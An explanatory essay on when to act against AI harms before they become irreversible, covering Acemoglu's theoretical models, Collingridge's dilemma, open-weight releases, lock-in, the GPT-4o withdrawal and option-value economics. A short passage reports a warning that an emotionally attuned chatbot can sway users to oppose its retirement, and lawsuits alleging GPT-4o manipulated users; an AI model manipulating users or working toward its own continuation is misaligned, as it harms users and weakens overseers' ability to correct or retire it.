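# Acting on AI harms before they become irreversible: the argument, and the problem of relying on theory

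## What is the argument for understanding AI's harms early?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its effects will prove harmful and when governments should step in. Some harms would be fairly easy to correct afterwards. Others might be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo them, or that undoing them would cost so much that it would probably never happen. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Because some harms might be irreversible, some researchers argue for examining them before there are data to show how large they are or whether they occur at all.

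The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) wrote in *Harms of AI* that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but that it might still be useful to understand them before they became "harder or even impossible to reverse". The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published the essay as a working paper, and it appeared again in 2023 as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

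Acemoglu's October 2021 slides, also titled *Harms of AI*, define AI as machine learning and other statistical techniques that use very large data sets to learn "narrow tasks". He was therefore concerned with technologies such as pricing software, social media feeds, workplace monitoring and facial recognition. He thought the fear that superhuman machines might turn against people was somewhat overblown, though it deserved monitoring and preparation.

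### The harms, and where they come from

*Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2023, Oxford chapter) covers the control of information, the labour market and democracy. On information, Acemoglu argues that companies with detailed data about their customers can charge each of them more, gain an advantage over rivals with less data, and exploit weaknesses that the customers do not recognise in themselves. In his model of data markets, people may also sell their data too cheaply, because other people's data already reveal most of it.

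On labour, he argues that firms automate too much because they ignore the losses of the workers they displace. AI could instead create new tasks for people, but he suspects that firms' incentives favour replacing workers. Workers who hand many decisions to machines may get worse at the decisions they keep, if skill at one task draws on practice at another. Closer monitoring also lets employers hold wages down.

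AI could harm democracy in more varied ways. Platforms that profit from users' attention have an incentive to build echo chambers. Online talk between near-strangers lacks the trust that political persuasion requires, so gossip may crowd out persuasion. Governments can use AI to stop protests before they start, and rulers who no longer fear protest have less reason to compromise. Automation may have a similar effect, since workers whom nobody needs gain little by striking.

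Acemoglu argues that none of these harms is inherent in the technology. "AI's harms are the harms of unregulated AI," he writes, and he traces them to choices that companies and governments make about what to build and how to use it. The case for early study depends on this claim, because if the harms result from choices, learning about them early could change those choices. If the harms were inherent, early knowledge would leave a society with little to decide except whether to have AI.

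He doubts that markets would make the change on their own. Companies that profit from a harmful use will pay researchers to improve it, which draws talent away from better uses. More competition may not help, because platforms competing for attention would each still have a reason to build echo chambers.

### What "theoretical" means here

Acemoglu said at the start of the chapter that his arguments were theoretical, and that there was too little empirical evidence to determine whether his mechanisms mattered in practice. He repeated this in the conclusion, where he accepted that rising market power, inequality, low wages and the poor state of democratic debate were real problems, but found too little evidence to be certain that AI had so far contributed seriously to them. He believed that several of the costs were real and might multiply. In a short summary for the economics site VoxEU,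 he made a stronger claim than these caveats allow, calling current AI technologies "more likely" to produce adverse social consequences than the promised gains.

A mechanism here is a chain of causes by which a use of AI would produce a harm. Theoretical evidence supports a claim through a mechanism or a model, without anyone having observed the effect. Empirical evidence comes from observing the effect, in an experiment or in use.

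One of the models in the appendix to Acemoglu's chapter makes the difference concrete. Two online shops sell to customers whose tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A customer values a perfectly fitting product at α, and loses β times the square of the distance between the product and their taste. Before AI, neither shop knows any individual's taste. Each sells one standard product, at opposite ends of the line, and competition keeps the price at β. The customers' total surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) is then

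α − 13β/12.

Now one shop gets AI that predicts the taste of each of its past customers, who make up half the market. It offers every one of them a perfect fit and charges the full α. The other shop, under less pressure, redesigns its product and raises its price as well. The customers' surplus falls to

β/48.

With α = 10 and β = 1, that is a drop from about 8.9 to about 0.02. The shops' profits rise from 1 to nearly 10, and the combined total goes up slightly because the products fit better. So the harm in this version is a transfer from customers to shops. Acemoglu points out that efficiency would also fall if higher prices led people to buy less.

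This evidence is theoretical, because the result follows from the model's assumptions rather than from observations of real shops. It is also sensitive to those assumptions. If each shop could get data about the other's customers, and the two could not collude, Acemoglu expects fierce competition and better outcomes for customers. Empirical evidence would come from comparing what people paid before and after real shops adopted such software, or from an experiment that gave personal prices to a random group of customers. Such a study might find that real predictions are too crude for shops to take much of anyone's surplus. But the model would still help researchers design the study, because it implies that prices should rise at the rival shop too, and they would miss that if they looked only at the shop with the AI.

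### From studying a harm to regulating it

Acemoglu does not number his premises, but the case for early study comes out roughly like this:

1. A use of AI could cause a certain harm.
2. Once the harm has happened on a large scale, it may be very costly or impossible to reverse.
3. Studying the harm now is cheap compared with suffering it.
4. So it is worth studying now.

A coherent mechanism is enough for premise 1, and premise 2 says only "may". Most of the work is done by premise 3, and it is easy to see why it is plausible. Take some made-up numbers: a harm that would cost $100 billion has a 1% chance of occurring, and a $10 million research programme would raise the chance of averting it by five percentage points. The expected saving is $50 million, five times the cost of the research. (This assumes that somebody can act on the findings. Research that changes no decision saves nothing.)

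In his slides, Acemoglu suggests that the shortage of data makes thinking about these questions perhaps even more valuable. That seems right for research, which is often most useful where people know least. It does not carry over to regulation, because a regulator who knows very little is more likely to target the wrong thing.

Getting to "regulate it now" therefore takes several more premises:

5. The harm is probable enough, and large enough, to outweigh the costs of the regulation, including any benefits of AI that it delays or prevents.
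6. The regulation would actually reduce the harm.
7. Waiting for better knowledge before acting would be worse than acting now.
8. Milder remedies would not be enough.

Acemoglu contributes most to premise 8, arguing that competition often fails to fix these problems and sometimes makes them worse. He supports premise 7 for some harms, especially political ones. On premise 6, he acknowledges that regulators would struggle to distinguish highly productive automation from automation that is barely profitable, or AI that creates new tasks from AI that replaces low-skilled workers. He sees these as measurement problems that more research might solve. He also warns that American and European rules may not be enough if China leaves the same practices almost completely unregulated.

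The argument depends most on premise 5, which Acemoglu's theory cannot establish. The shop model shows how customers could lose out, but not how often real markets resemble the model, and Acemoglu says the evidence cannot settle whether his mechanisms are important. Yet he concludes that the best way to prevent these harms is to regulate AI and redirect research. On a charitable reading, this advice is conditional, since he writes at one point that the harms, "if proved important", cannot be avoided in an unregulated market. He would then be explaining what to do if premise 5 is true and leaving empirical researchers to find out whether it is.

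### The precautionary regulatory principle

Acemoglu is willing to act sooner on technologies that affect political discourse and democratic politics. They are his prime candidates for a "precautionary regulatory principle", which would use regulation in advance to slow the use of AI, especially where its harms would be politically and socially harder to remedy after large-scale use.

Political harms can damage the means of repairing them. Voters and legislators can still respond after AI raises prices unfairly, but if AI weakens democratic politics, it also weakens scrutiny of those who benefit from the damage, so a later remedy becomes less likely. This argument is also theoretical, but because of it, premise 7 has a firmer basis for political harms than for, say, personalised pricing.

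The principle calls for slowing the use of a technology rather than banning it. Acemoglu goes further on AI-powered weapons, and suggests that governments should perhaps regulate them before they are fully developed. The principle sets no standard for how probable a harm must be to justify a slowdown. Difficulty of redress is a reason to accept weaker evidence than usual, but without some limit on how much weaker, one could invoke the principle against almost any political use of AI, including uses that would help voters.

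Acemoglu also warns that history is full of governments and powerful interest groups that opposed new technologies, "with disastrous consequences for economic growth", and he insists that redirecting technology "does not mean withholding technological advances". This warning belongs under premise 5, as one of the downsides of regulating. It also suggests that a company threatened by a new AI product would have a strong reason to describe the product as a danger to society.

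### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Evgeny Morozov quotes the passage in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, so much else depended on cars that change was hard. Collingridge called this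 growing dependence entrenchment.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment.

Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge gave up on. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car was also a new technology in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. I find this correction persuasive. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*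 (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) quotes Collingridge as saying that a technology's future development "cannot be foreseen in any detail", which leaves some room for rough foresight.

Theory can supply some of that rough foresight, which is what Acemoglu's approach adds to Collingridge's account. By modeling a technology before it is widely used, researchers can identify who would lose and under what conditions, and which remedies would probably fail. Acemoglu similarly says that he aims to understand potential harms well enough to know how to track and regulate AI's progress, though he acknowledges that AI's breadth makes its negative effects quite difficult to foresee.

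Theory can predict some kinds of harm better than others. Edward Parson, an environmental law scholar, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that Collingridge's dilemma is less severe when a technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already know what combustion emits. Control has been harder where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, and where the technology is loosely defined. Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies.

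The harms Acemoglu describes fall somewhere in between. Economists have long studied price discrimination and the monitoring of workers, so the mechanisms are familiar. But the size of each effect depends on how people behave, which can change as the technology spreads. Nobody can calculate how many voters will stop trusting the news the way an engineer can calculate a furnace's sulphur emissions from the coal it burns.

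## What makes a harm from AI hard to reverse?

The case for early study requires only that some harms may be hard to reverse, but anyone who wants to act early against a particular harm has to explain why that harm would be hard to reverse. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers listing a model's systemic risks must already consider whether the damage is "difficult or impossible to reverse", according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

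Harms from AI can be hard to reverse for very different reasons. A company may regret publishing a file but be unable to recall the copies other people have made. An organisation may depend so heavily on a product that giving it up would be ruinous. Or a harm may weaken the voters, courts and officials who would have to correct it. The evidence that a harm is irreversible is far stronger in some of these cases than in others.

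### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can change the model, or switch it off, for every user at once. A company that publishes them (an "open-weight" release) gives up that power. People download the file, retrain it for their own purposes and pass it on. If the company discovers that the model is good at writing malware, it can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

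Expert assessments agree that releasing an AI model's weights is hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which experts from 30 countries contributed, found no way to roll back all existing copies of an open-weight model or ensure they receive safety updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases "irreversible" without qualification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards fairly easily, and recommends testing models before release for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining to do harm.

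The claim that a model's release is irreversible is about as well established as anything in this field, and it rests on how computer files work rather than on statistics. Whether the harm is also irreversible is a separate question. A model that finds flaws in software could circulate for decades and become less dangerous every year as programmers repair the flaws it can find. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might do all its damage in a week, and later fixes could not undo the deaths.

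*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong, because years of releases without a catastrophe are some evidence that models of the strength released so far are safe. They are poor evidence about much stronger models, whose harms people might discover only after copies had spread.

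The 2025 safety report also describes a broad agreement that people should judge open releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a release would lead to 100 extra frauds a month, and that a rival would publish an equally capable model eight months later anyway. The release then adds 800 frauds, even though its copies last forever. If no rival would follow, the total has no such limit. The 2026 report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so the case where a rival soon follows is often the realistic one. But if every company excuses its own release by pointing to the next company's, all of them may publish something that none would have published alone.

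Leaked personal data also cannot be recalled, but some kinds stay useful to thieves for longer than others. A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, but nobody can replace a fingerprint. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

Deleting data may also achieve less than it seems to. In Acemoglu's model of data markets, a platform estimates each person's traits from noisy data, and one person's data help it to estimate another's. If two people's traits are almost perfectly correlated, and the trait and the noise each have a variance of 1, both people's data together remove two-thirds of the platform's uncertainty about either of them (measured as squared error). If one of them has her record deleted, the other person's data still remove half of the uncertainty about her, so deletion erases only a quarter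 of what the platform had learned about her. With a correlation of 0.5, deletion would erase about three-quarters. How much privacy someone can regain through deletion therefore depends on how closely people resemble one another in the data, which researchers would have to measure.

### Costs that grow with use

A hospital may be unable to afford to replace a piece of software, even though it can physically uninstall it. This is an example of Collingridge's entrenchment. The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar process as technological momentum, which a technology gains as people build factories, careers, training courses and laws around it. The result may be lock-in, where leaving costs more than staying, even for users who regret adopting the technology.

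Suppose that clinics adopt an AI tool for assessing patients, and that it does $100,000 of net harm per clinic per year. To go back, a clinic must retrain its staff and restore its old system. This becomes more expensive as more clinics adopt the tool, because fewer people still teach or supply the old method. Assume that going back costs each clinic $500 times the number of clinics using the tool.

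| Clinics using the tool | Harm per year | One-off cost for all of them to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 200 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 500 | $50 million | $125 million |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $500 million |

Once more than 200 clinics use the tool, going back costs more than the harm it would prevent in a year. A health minister who has to justify the expense within one annual budget will leave the tool in place, even though everyone recognises the harm.

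Even a patient government may be right to keep the tool. With 1,000 clinics, going back would cost $500 million and avoid $100 million of harm a year, so the change would pay for itself in five years. But if the clinics will replace the tool in four years anyway, going back would avoid only $400 million of harm, and the government should keep the tool even though the country would have been better off never adopting it. If patients suffer the harm but clinics pay for the change, the clinics may also refuse to make it even when it is clearly worthwhile.

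This argument assumes that the cost per clinic of going back rises with adoption. If it stayed at $50,000, going back would always cost half as much as one year's harm, and the tool would never become entrenched, however popular it was. The cost could rise because workers lose a skill through disuse or because suppliers go out of business. Wide use alone does not establish lock-in, so someone has to find out what leaving would cost and whether that cost is growing.

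### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally tested how dependent users were on one of its models in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Free users did not get it back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

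Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), describes users for whom the withdrawal of GPT-4o was like losing a friend. More than a third of those in her sample of nearly 1,500 posts treated the model as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records the more practical complaints that the newer model missed context and that people who relied on GPT-4o deserved proper notice.

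Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that users' attachment to a model can quickly shorten the time companies and regulators have to change it, because users experience a safety update as the removal of a friend. He collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours of the episode and found expressions of attachment in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts and 29 of the 76 English ones. He recommends gradual rollouts, short periods in which both the old and new models are available, and measuring attachment before it becomes widespread.

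The mechanism is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Naito searched for reactions to the withdrawal, so his sample doesn't cover users who did not mind. He coded the posts himself, and the second coder was GPT-5, the model many of the users were complaining about. He acknowledges that his figures are descriptive and cannot show causes.

Later events suggest the window can open again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more of the warmth and customisation users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Supporters disputed what that number meant. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a petition in which they objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could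 not choose GPT-4o at all. An older petition passed 20,000 signatures. OpenAI went ahead anyway, and on 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters.

Developers could still use some versions of the model through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models. OpenAI set an end date of 23 October 2026 for the earliest of these versions, and its list of retirements gives 14 January 2027 for the remaining general-purpose ones. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the later group, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable.

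Users' dependence on GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal for paying ChatGPT users by about six months. Withdrawing the model seems to have become easier over that time, as substitutes improved and most people moved on, whereas in the clinic example withdrawal becomes harder. OpenAI gave product reasons for retiring GPT-4o, so the case is not a clean test of a safety rule. 量子位 recounts that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If those claims are true, the delay prolonged the harm.

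Some of GPT-4o's supporters now ask OpenAI to publish its weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation pointed out that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The coalition also asked for a smaller concession, a promise not to delete the model. The two requests differ greatly in how reversible they are. As long as OpenAI keeps the weights private, it can bring GPT-4o back or leave it retired. Publishing or deleting them would end that choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept the choice open for its own models in November 2025 by promising to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released.

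### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic has given up much more freedom in its spending. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus for the company's planned public share sale, and CNA carried the Reuters report of 29 September 2026 as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing infrastructure from six partners, and said that about 80% of this was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

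The 80% comes from published amounts. Anthropic committed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and it had about $161.2 billion of lease obligations for equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom. These add up to $413.7 billion. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion of capacity from the chip company AMD.

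If Anthropic decided one of its models was too dangerous and stopped running it, the company would save little, because it has to pay for most of the computing power whether it uses it or not. But its income could fall quickly. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The $413.7 billion is about 25 times the company's revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

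That revenue figure comes from the public version of the filing, dated 26 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic redacted the total of its commitments in that version but disclosed that some run until 2045. MarketWatch estimated that the commitments could reach $807 billion. That estimate includes spending that may never happen, so it does not show that the fixed obligations have grown since the draft.

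The contracts are good evidence of sunk costs, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could not stop a harmful use of AI. It has to pay for the computing power, but it could run a safer model on it or use it for research. Its partners might also rather renegotiate than bankrupt a customer. The commitments do make a long pause more expensive, and the company's managers would feel this most if pausing meant missing a payment.

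### Reversals that worked

Wide adoption alone does not make a technology irreversible. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched on its face-recognition feature. On 2 November 2021, Meta nevertheless announced that it would shut down the system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, which are numerical descriptions of faces that software can match against new photos.

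Several things made the shutdown easy. Meta controlled the whole system and could delete the templates. Users kept their photos and lost only some conveniences, such as automatic tag suggestions. Meta earned its money from advertising rather than from the system. Keeping the system had also become expensive. A 2008 Illinois law required companies to get people's consent before collecting their facial data, and Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it.

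The reversal was incomplete, however. Meta kept the underlying software, and in 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces. Meta also could not retrieve what others had copied. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, had already collected billions of photos from Facebook and other websites.

School phone bans are a useful comparison, although they deal with a habit rather than an AI system. France banned pupils from using phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018. The Netherlands largely removed them from secondary classrooms in 2024, and New York State introduced restrictions for the whole school day in 2025, ten years after New York City had lifted an earlier ban. By then phones were part of nearly every teenager's social life. A pupil who gave hers up alone would have missed her friends'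 messages, but she would miss far fewer if the whole school stopped at once.

This points to a flaw in the clinic example. Going back was expensive for each clinic because the others had also abandoned the old method. If all 1,000 went back together, teachers and suppliers of that method would have customers again, and the cost might be far below $500,000 each. So leaving alone can cost a user much more than leaving with everyone else. Schools had the authority to organise such a change, and lockers are cheap. A government would find it harder to get thousands of firms to give up a profitable AI system, partly because rivals abroad could keep using it.

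### Harms that weaken the people who would correct them

Those reversals relied on institutions that still worked. Illinois had legislators who could pass a privacy law and courts that could enforce it. Acemoglu's precautionary regulatory principle is meant for cases where AI damages such institutions. The longer a use of AI distorts public debate, the harder it could become for voters to tell who is responsible, and the less likely a remedy would be.

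Suppose a healthy democracy has a 40% chance each year of passing a law that fixes a harm from AI. The chance that it still has no such law after ten years is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that each year without a law cuts the next year's chance by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, then to 22.5%, and so on. The chance of having no law after ten years rises to about 17.5%, and even with unlimited time there is about a 16% chance that the law never passes. The harm can therefore be irreversible in the strict sense, although a remedy remains possible every year.

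The result depends heavily on how fast the damage accumulates. If each year without a law reduced the chance of passing one by 5% instead of 25%, the probability that the legislature never acts would be far below 1%. Acemoglu does not claim to know this rate. The irreversibility of political harms is therefore an assumption with a coherent mechanism behind it, and whether it holds depends as much on the size of the effect as on its direction.

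A related argument is that AI products create groups with an interest in defending them. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that Anthropic's computing commitments give it a strong incentive to oppose any pause, and that once pension funds own its shares, a "vast investor constituency" will oppose one too. A release reported by The Korea Times offers some circumstantial support. Anthropic released a new model shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. But competition with OpenAI could explain that release just as well, and the shares had not yet gone on sale. The opinion piece offers no evidence about how investors have behaved in comparable cases.

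Investors who lobby against a rule make it harder to pass, as tobacco companies and carmakers have often done. That is a serious obstacle, but everyone else can still judge the product and vote against it. Acemoglu's mechanism requires the technology to impair that judgment. A chatbot could conceivably do this to its own users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its retirement. The protests over GPT-4o fit this account, but people may simply have been defending a product they found useful. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to warmer and colder versions of the same model, and later ask them to judge evidence that it was harmful. If those who had used the warmer version dismissed sound evidence more often, that would be evidence that a chatbot can impair its users'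 judgment of it. It would be much harder to test whether whole electorates become less able to correct a mistake.

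## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Suppose a government thinks a use of AI could do harm that is hard to reverse, but probably won't. A permanent ban would probably give up the benefits for nothing, while allowing the use immediately might cause lasting harm. The government could instead delay the use and decide once it knows more. Economists have a method for working out when such a delay is worthwhile, which they first developed for forests and wild land.

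### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if the development cannot be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land as it is. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner might use a best guess for the unknown value and build if the estimated net benefit is positive. Both papers showed that this method leads to too much building, even if the planner is not averse to risk, because it ignores the value of being able to build the road later while the forest is still there.

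The same reasoning works for a use of AI. In this made-up example, the use brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 40 in each period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if no one has used it.

Assume first that nobody can stop the use once it has begun. Starting now brings 20 in benefits over the two periods, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so starting is worth 4. Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance that people learn the use is safe, start it and gain 10. If they learn it is harmful, they don't start it and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as starting now.

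Now assume that people can stop at any time. Starting now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 in the first period. In the second period they continue only if the use is safe, which is worth 8, so the total is 10. Waiting is still worth 8.

| | Start now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the use | 4 | 8 |
| People can stop the use | 10 | 8 |

The benefits, the harm and the probability are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in whether stopping is possible, and that difference changes which decision is right.

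Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calculates it by comparing two planners who both wait. One expects to learn the truth before deciding about the second period, so waiting is worth 8. The other goes by averages and plans to start in the second period regardless, for an expected gain of 10 − 8 = 2. The option value is the difference, 6. A planner who goes by averages would also wrongly choose to start now, because the gain from starting now is 4, which is more than 2.

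If the probability of harm is p, starting an irreversible use is worth 20 − 80p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so waiting is better once p exceeds about 14%. If people can stop the use, waiting is better only once p exceeds 25%. So when p is between about 14% and 25%, a reversible use should go ahead, but an otherwise identical irreversible one should wait.

If people who start now have only a probability η (eta) of being unable to stop, starting is worth 10 − 6η, and waiting is better when η is above one third. A regulator who wants to delay something on these grounds would therefore need to estimate both the harm and how likely users are to be unable to stop.

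People must also be able to learn something during the delay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, says option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If there were only a one-in-five chance of the truth coming out by the second period, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, and starting now would be better even though nobody could stop later. According to a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the basic result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people care strongly enough about keeping their consumption steady over time.

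Research can be worth even more than delay. If a study could show before the first period whether the technology was safe, people would use it in both periods if it was and in neither if it wasn't. This is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is 8 more than waiting. If people could stop the use, there would be no reason to delay it, but research would still be worth 6. So the argument for studying a harm early applies to many more uses of AI than the argument for delaying them.

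"Waiting" can mean opposite things in debates about AI. In the example, people wait to use the technology, which may require a government to restrict it now. Opponents of regulation want governments to wait before making rules. Option value supports whichever step is easier to undo. If a government can lift a restriction next year but nobody could undo the use, the restriction should come first. But the OECD points out that policy costs may also be irreversible, for instance when a rule makes companies buy equipment that has no other purpose. A rule that drove a whole industry abroad would be a more serious case, and option value would count against it.

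### From two periods to a whole economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Acemoglu and fellow MIT economist Todd Lensman, applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may also lead to a "disaster", which here means that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Their examples are disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production.

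If the disaster comes, sectors that use the new technology suffer damages for as long as they keep using it. Some can go back to the old technology, but others never can. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even if they turn out to harm learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a constant chance of arriving each year. Every year without a disaster is therefore a little reassuring, and people revise its probability downwards. With a starting probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster that is really coming, the probability after t quiet years is

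μ = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t)).

After 30 years, this has fallen to 5.3%.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the loss it should expect from getting stuck. In symbols, a sector switches if

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)].

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is this year's gain. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance each year that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the probability of getting stuck this year.

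The bracket is the loss from getting stuck with the new technology. Its first term is the value of everything the sector would have produced with the old technology. The second is the value of all future damages minus the value of what the sector still produces with the new technology. Here δ (delta) is the size of the damages relative to the technology's quality. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ (rho).

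Acemoglu and Lensman chose these values for their main illustration:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial probability of a disaster | 20% |
| Average time until a disaster arrives, if one is coming | 20 years (λ = 0.05) |
| Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| Yearly damages in an affected sector | 1 to 5 times its output |
| Discount rate | 4% |
| Growth of the old technology | 2% a year |
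| Growth of the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% a year |

The two technologies start out equally good, and α is 1 in every sector.

In year 30, with the slower growth rate, a sector that would suffer damages of twice its output should switch to the new technology. If its output with the old technology is 1, the new technology would produce 1.197, a gain of 0.197 this year. If the sector got stuck, it would lose old output worth 1/0.02 = 50 and suffer net damages worth 1.197/0.014 = 85.5, for a total of 135.5. The chance of getting stuck this year is 5.3% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.13%, so the expected loss is 0.179, slightly less than the gain. A sector with damages of three times its output has an expected loss of 0.292 and should wait.

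### Decades of delay

The same condition can also give the largest damages at which a sector should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman call this threshold L. With α equal to 1, their equation 8 amounts to

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(ρ − g_O)].

In year 30 of the slower case, O/N is 0.835 and μλη is 0.00132. The bracketed term is 124.7 − 41.8 = 82.9, and multiplying it by 0.014 and adding 1 gives L = 2.16. Damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5, so the share of sectors below the threshold is (2.16 − 1)/4, or 29%. The results for other years, assuming no disaster has happened yet, are as follows.

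| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, slower growth | Sectors that should have switched, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. The equation gives about 43 and 59 years. In the slower case, no sector should switch for the first 18 years.

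Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster. Halving that probability, whether from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%, lets a sector accept about twice the damages from getting stuck. The fall from 4% to 2% takes fewer years, because after a long quiet period each further year lowers the probability by a larger proportion. But in the working-paper version of the study, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found that if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much harm they risk, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

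The delays rest on the assumption that years without visible harm are evidence of low risk. A wave of cyberattacks would be hard to miss, so several years without one would be good evidence. But a slow loss of trust in elections might go unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of visible harm would be weak evidence that it wasn't happening. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast regardless of how many sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans objects that some harms may appear only when the technology is used, in which case delaying its use would also delay learning about them.

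### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

If a technology is better and allows faster growth, the first sectors switch to it after about 9 years instead of 18. But after about 22 years, adoption is lower than it would be with slower growth.

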